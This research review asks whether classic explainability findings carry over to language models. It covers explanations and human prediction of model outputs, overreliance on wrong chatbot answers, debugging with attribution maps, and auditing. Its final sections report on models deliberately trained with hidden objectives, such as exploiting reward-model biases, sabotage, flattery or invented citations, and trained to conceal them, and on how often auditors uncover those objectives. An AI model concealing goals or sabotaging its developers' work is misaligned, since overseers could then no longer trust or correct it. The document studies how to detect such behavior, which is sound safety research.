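The finding that explanations rarely help people predict a model's outputs **holds in changed form** for instruction-tuned models. Written explanations help language models make such predictions on some narrow tasks, but the finding is about people. The only evidence from people who made predictions comes from 28 participants and one model, GPT-4, and their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. This is also analogous evidence, because the explanations were text GPT-4 wrote, not the output of methods such as LIME.

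Most of the models that Mayne and colleagues studied were reasoning models, so there is fairly broad evidence that language models can use reasoning models' explanations to predict what those models will do. None of these studies had people predict the outputs of a reasoning model or a base model.

For saliency highlights on generated text, the finding is **not tested**. A search found no published study in which people used such highlights to predict what a generative model would do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores explanations based on input features, but the predictions are made by a second model trained for the purpose, not by people. The researchers justify this by citing a correlation between such scores and human ratings of usefulness. But in Hase and Bansal's study, students' ratings did not predict how well they predicted the model's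 behavior.

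## Explanations and reliance on wrong answers

Most people who read a model's explanation want to know whether to accept its answer, not to predict its next output. An explanation could help by exposing a bad reason for a wrong answer. It could also make every answer more convincing, and so increase overreliance (accepting a model's wrong answers).

### How better accuracy can hide overreliance

Many early user studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone did better than people working with it. Anything that made people accept its advice more often would have improved their results.

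The arithmetic is simple for questions with two possible answers. If the AI is right on a share $p$ of the questions, and people accept a share $a_R$ of its right answers and $a_W$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

$$p\,a_R + (1-p)(1-a_W)$$

Suppose explanations make people 10 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 87% of the time, as it was in one of the reviewed studies, people's accuracy rises by 7.4 points, even though they are no better at spotting mistakes. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy does not change.

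Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. About 100 people did each task in each condition.

One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation for the answer, and some of them saw one for the AI's second choice as well. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words that LIME picked out. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

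On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time by themselves, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME highlights supporting that answer. No explanation made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews, and they were told after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to ignore the AI.

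### Why trust ratings and prediction tests mislead

Measuring overreliance requires showing people wrong answers and recording how often they accept them. Asking people how much they trust the system is easier, but *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that their ratings can favor the wrong type of explanation.

Participants judged whether photographed meals contained more than a certain percentage of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. The 65 people who saw both kinds trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredients.

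In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, as in the simulatability tests, instead of judging the meals themselves. They predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation, and this time they trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the advice.

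### Explanations that make checking easier

People may skip an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as solving the problem, because they gain little by reading it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits led out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path to the exit it had chosen, and if that exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

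In an experiment with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, although the researchers had expected it to reduce overreliance in the 25 × 25 mazes. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which take much longer to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to read, and also fell when a correct answer earned more money.

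Fok and Weld (2023) generalize this in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and that its faithfulness is largely irrelevant. For example, a path through a maze is hard to find but easy to check. A list of the words that influenced a sentiment classifier doesn't allow a comparable check, because knowing how the classifier decided doesn't establish whether the review is positive.

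Fok and Weld sorted 29 published tests by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answers. In the five tests where they did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores were enough to produce this gain without explanations. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the studies' results had been published. Checking was also unusually dependable in the maze experiments, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw.

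The best evidence for highlights comes from people doing their own jobs. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), Siemens factory workers looked for defects in photographs of electronic products, and 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI's score for each image, and half of the conditions added a heat map of the regions that most affected the score. The table gives average percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on images with a problem and the accuracy on images without one.

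| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

With heat maps, the factory workers followed more right predictions and overruled more wrong ones. The workers could also compare the marked spot with a photograph of a faultless product to see whether a part was missing. The radiologists followed more right predictions but overruled fewer wrong ones, as Bansal and colleagues' results would suggest. Their accuracy still improved because the gain outweighed the loss. Both results fit Fok and Weld's rule fairly well, since the photograph let the workers check a prediction, while a radiologist usually cannot settle whether a shadow is a lesion by looking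 again.

### What an assistant's explanation is about

A LIME explanation is meant to show why a classifier gave its answer, so it can expose a poor reason, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup example, even when the answer is right. A chatbot usually explains an answer by giving reasons to believe it, such as population figures when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such an explanation is an argument that the answer is right and may not describe how the model reached it.

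A reader can check the population of Brazil without knowing anything about the model, so an unfaithful explanation may still be a sound argument. The danger is that a language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

Some of the older experiments already used explanations that gave reasons to accept an answer, with arguments for the logic questions and paths through the mazes. Those results should carry over to assistants more readily than results on highlighted words.

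### Explanations and sources from a chatbot

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to mislead. When GPT-3.5's explanation supported the wrong verdict, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help and 54% for people who read Wikipedia passages. But the people with no help did not see GPT-3.5's verdict either, so the verdict alone may have misled those who read the explanation. Each condition also had only 16 people.

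Kim and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a made-up chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. The researchers varied whether the answer was right, whether an explanation followed it, and whether there were links to three sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

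| Response | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of accepting a right answer by about 1.8 (regression coefficient 0.60, *p* = 0.002). It also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points, which by itself could be due to chance. But with sources, an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points, and the two comparisons together are fairly good evidence of overreliance.

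Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. When responses included an explanation but no sources, right answers averaged 5.52 and wrong ones 5.51. Explanations also made participants more confident in their own answers, whether the response was right or wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Sources had a better effect. Shown without an explanation, sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10 points (an interaction coefficient of −0.83, *p* = 0.002). Averaged over right and wrong responses, people were correct 44.5% of the time with bare answers, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. Adding an explanation to the sources therefore did not improve overall accuracy.

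This benefit is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, participants who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none, but those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which users cannot take for granted with every chatbot.

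Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Most people still accepted the wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though less often than when the explanation was consistent (69.7% compared with 83.3%, *p* = 0.002). The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

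Kim and colleagues obtained the explanations for wrong answers by asking GPT-4o why those answers were correct. They say the explanations resembled GPT-4o's ordinary responses, but when a model makes a mistake unprompted, its explanation may reveal the error more often or less often than these did.

### Reasoning traces, summaries and both sides

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on exam problems too hard for most participants to solve. The participants were high school graduates. Each saw eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 25 people, who earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

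One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a short summary of the trace, a separate justification of the answer, or arguments for and against it. The table shows how often each group judged an answer to be correct.

| Explanation | R1 right | R1 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
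| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that traces, like justifications, increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Only the one-sided justification raised acceptance of wrong answers, by just 3.8 points. The group with no explanation had the highest "false trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, at 47.3%.

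Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so two groups could easily differ by 7 points by chance, and the paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons. The advantage of arguments for and against is therefore promising but uncertain.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of the traces, which R1 had written on the way to its answer, but for 83% of the one-sided justifications, which a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written without taking part in producing the answer. As in the meal experiment, people's impressions were unreliable, in this case about where an explanation came from.

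### Errors in the reasoning that readers miss

Readers can avoid overrelying on a model by noticing mistakes in its reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people notice such mistakes. The researchers showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, a model's written reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. In some of the reasoning, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

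People reported an error in 69% of the arguments with a planted contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the arguments with no planted error, so they probably noticed fewer than 39% of the missing steps. Some may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Missing steps were the most common error an AI judge found in unaltered reasoning from six models.

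People who reported an error in flawed reasoning trusted the system much less than those who missed it, with average ratings of 1.99 and 3.12 on a seven-point scale. People who read reasoning without errors gave an average rating of 3.23, close to that of people who missed the error. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but did not raise their trust.

Participants were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so they probably read it more critically than they would in ordinary use. Every condition included reasoning, so the experiment cannot show that the reasoning itself increased acceptance. It also used moral questions, on which disagreeing with the official label is not always a mistake.

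### Remedies and controls

One classic remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people were most accurate when they had to do this. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study that tried related measures, such as making people wait for an explanation. People accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

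None of the four language-model experiments above tested this remedy. Palod and colleagues asked participants who said they knew the solution immediately to answer first, but this applied in every condition, so the effect of deciding first can't be isolated from their results.

Researchers have tried other ways to reduce reliance on language models' wrong answers. When Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 argue both for and against each claim, people's accuracy in judging the claims rose from 35% to 56% where its ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues encouraged 16 people to question ChatGPT further about its answers. Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases, and their confidence rose more often than it fell. Palod and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues found that several interventions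 reduced overreliance on language models' advice without improving people's ability to rely on it appropriately.

None of the four experiments included an empty explanation as a control, meaning one that has the length and tone of a real explanation but gives no reason for the answer. If an empty explanation raised acceptance as much as a real one, the content of the argument would not be what persuaded people. Fok and Weld cite evidence from older systems that an explanation can increase trust regardless of its quality.

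Comparing an explained answer with a bare one does not fully isolate the effect of the explanation, because people expect a chatbot to say more than one sentence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against the chatbot, Theta, when it gave no explanation. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from distrust of bare answers rather than from the persuasiveness of explanations.

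### Verdict

The finding that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answer, even when it is wrong, **holds** for instruction-tuned models. The best evidence is Kim and colleagues' experiment, which used prepared responses to difficult factual questions. This evidence is analogous because the explanations gave arguments for an answer, while most classic studies used highlights meant to show a classifier's reasons. Explanations moderately increased acceptance of wrong answers, and sources reduced it.

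This conclusion does not extend to reasoning models. The one experiment that showed people reasoning traces found no increase in acceptance of wrong answers, but it had too few participants to rule one out. None of these studies tested explanations from base models.

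## Using explanations to find faults in a model

Developers also use explanations to look for faults in a model before anyone uses it. LIME, for example, revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on words like "Posting". Such success stories leave out the faults that people missed. To measure how often explanations help, researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether people can find it.

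### Four faults in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods on four kinds of fault. To create one of these faults, they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network assigned 97% of empty backgrounds to the matching animal, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

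Most of the maps revealed this fault. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the background, using the similarity measure SSIM. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they were the only methods that beat random deletion in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. In a more lenient test, the researchers compared each map with the same method's map of the empty background, and every method scored at least 0.78.

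The maps were much less useful for the other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. A mislabeled image got nearly the same map as it did from a network trained with the right label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99).
- **Reset weights.** Guided Backpropagation failed again, as in the 2018 randomization test, and so did several similar methods.
- **The wrong kind of picture.** Networks trained on digits or animals often gave pictures of clothes maps that looked like those from a network trained on clothes.

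In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the background model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway.

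People more firmly rejected the models with other faults, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch shortcuts with maps, because a model that relies on a shortcut can predict correctly until the shortcut stops working. The researchers also note that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

### Not knowing what to look for

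In a more realistic case, an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

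The table shows SSIM scores for hand X-rays with the tag as the cue. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged X-ray, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
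| Flawed and sound networks' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

If the engineer examines a tagged X-ray, the maps highlight the tag (first row). But they highlight it almost as much when the network ignores it (second row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a fault.

The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged X-rays. The researchers conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. By their own standard, however, the two networks' maps are only weakly similar for three of the methods. The difference would still be of little use, because an engineer rarely has a sound copy of the network to compare with, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all.

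No method reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV, which tests whether a network's output depends on a user-defined concept, detected the tag and the stripes and was less prone to false alarms. But it can detect them only if the user thinks to test for them.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

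| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. The warning alone did not change the median rating, so people needed both a suspicion and a tool that could test it. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV may have raised some doubt, since the median rating with each was one point lower for the flawed model than for the sound one, but a neutral rating would probably not stop a release.

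### Why a model chose the wrong token

With a generative model, a developer often starts from a visible mistake and wants to know its cause. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, find the first wrong token in an answer and explain why the model preferred it to a right one. The quantity they explain is the difference between the two tokens' logits:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{right token})$$

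Their method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, works backward through the network and divides this difference among the earlier tokens. A token with a positive score pushed the model toward the mistake, and one with a negative score pushed it toward the right choice. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

For example, a prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction should have made a comma less likely. It clearly had this effect in the 4-billion-parameter version, but not in Qwen3-0.6B.

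Tan and colleagues collected failures on four standard benchmarks, but many were unsuitable for the method. To use a failure, they had to identify the first wrong token and a replacement that led to a correct answer. They also required a logit difference above 1, meaning the model gave the wrong token more than 2.7 times the probability of the right one.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
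| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

In most usable cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the token scores alone showed an apparent cause, usually that the model had given too little weight to a relevant word. On MATH, a substantial share of failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the layers. In one case, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 was about 1.40 instead of 1.41, an arithmetic error that no word in the prompt could explain.

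The method therefore explained at most about a fifth of all the failures collected on the three benchmarks where it worked best. The researchers also already knew the mistake when they read each map, which makes it easy to accept a plausible cause. But in a stricter check, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from making the mistake.

Attribution can also start from a suspected bias. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) added "You are a woman" or "You are a man" to neutral requests, producing 240 prompts that led to stereotyped answers. Its method scores each meaningful word by how far the word moves the answer towards a chosen idea, such as "woman". The paper reports that the method identified the sources of bias well on three instruction-tuned models. However, as with TCAV,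 the auditor has to choose the idea first.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

Researchers run auditing games to test whether auditors can discover a fault they do not suspect. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training scored answers. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* points out that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have since used AI agents as auditors.

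In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison. They trained 56 versions of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. In each run, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tools had 16 runs.

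With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful added tool had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, and it raised success to 58.0%. A tool that had the target write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and one that supplied the first words of the target's answers reached 51.6%. None of these tools requires access to the target's activations.

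Tools that read or changed the activations did worse. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the more effective training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group. Steering the model towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because it led to confessions of faults the model did not have.

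Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. On one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two tools that only prompted the model. In another case, where the model cheated on coding tests, the autoencoder found features for programming-contest formats, and the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles.

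The comparison is somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. Sheshadri and colleagues ran them on 50 generic prompts, which may never trigger a behavior that appears only in special circumstances. The agent, however, could guide the best prompting tools with hints. A stronger auditor might also make better use of the features. Still, the result agrees with Karvonen and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders did not help other models predict surprising behavior.

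Carefully reading a model's test conversations can expose a flaw that is not well hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a researcher five versions of Claude, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. Using about 2,100 test conversations per model from an automated agent, the researcher identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging hid the few damning conversations. However, the researcher knew to look for sabotage, and the models had not been trained to conceal it.

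### Reading the training data

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) compared internal tools with a search of the training data. The test model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same kind of hidden objective as the model in the 2025 game. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an agent had to find out that the model knew its odd habits exploited these biases.

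Their new tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the language model. One describes a list of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions often contain invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across tokens.

According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with this tool but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% of runs. Agents that could only talk to the model or use a sparse autoencoder almost never succeeded. Agents that could search the pretraining data often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the tool gave them no further benefit. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from that data, and the tool did help them. Sparse autoencoders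 did not reliably help in any condition.

The search succeeded partly because the researchers planted the flaw using documents that described it outright. A fault that developed through rewards might leave no such documents. Earlier results suggest that sparse autoencoders can also depend on having the right documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in a 2025 study succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the flawed model's own data, but failed with one trained on data that left out the Oxford documents. They suggest that such an autoencoder may mainly be a complicated way of searching the data.

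The new tool helped explain a fault in a real model, which is some evidence that it can be useful outside a game. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had inferred, on little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They already knew about the fault, so the tool helped only in finding its unsuspected cause. They do not report how many other leads they followed without success.

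### Verdicts

In classic research, explanations could confirm a suspected fault if it was visible, though they also raised false alarms. This finding **holds in changed form** for small instruction-tuned models. Attribution can often show which words led to a known mistake, but only for the minority of failures caused by one wrong token. This evidence is analogous, because the researchers explained natural mistakes and biased answers instead of planting a fault in the model. There is also a little evidence for reasoning models, because Qwen3-4B used its reasoning mode on GAIA2.

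The finding that explanations do not reliably reveal an unsuspected fault **holds** for sparse autoencoders on instruction-tuned models. The autoencoders revealed little beyond what questioning the model did, and searching the training data worked better where the data described the fault. Natural language autoencoders have had some success, but they failed in most runs when the agent using them had no training data to search.

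For token attributions, the finding about unsuspected faults is **not tested** on generative models. A search for audits of models with planted flaws found none that gave auditors these attributions. It also found no tests of either finding on base models.
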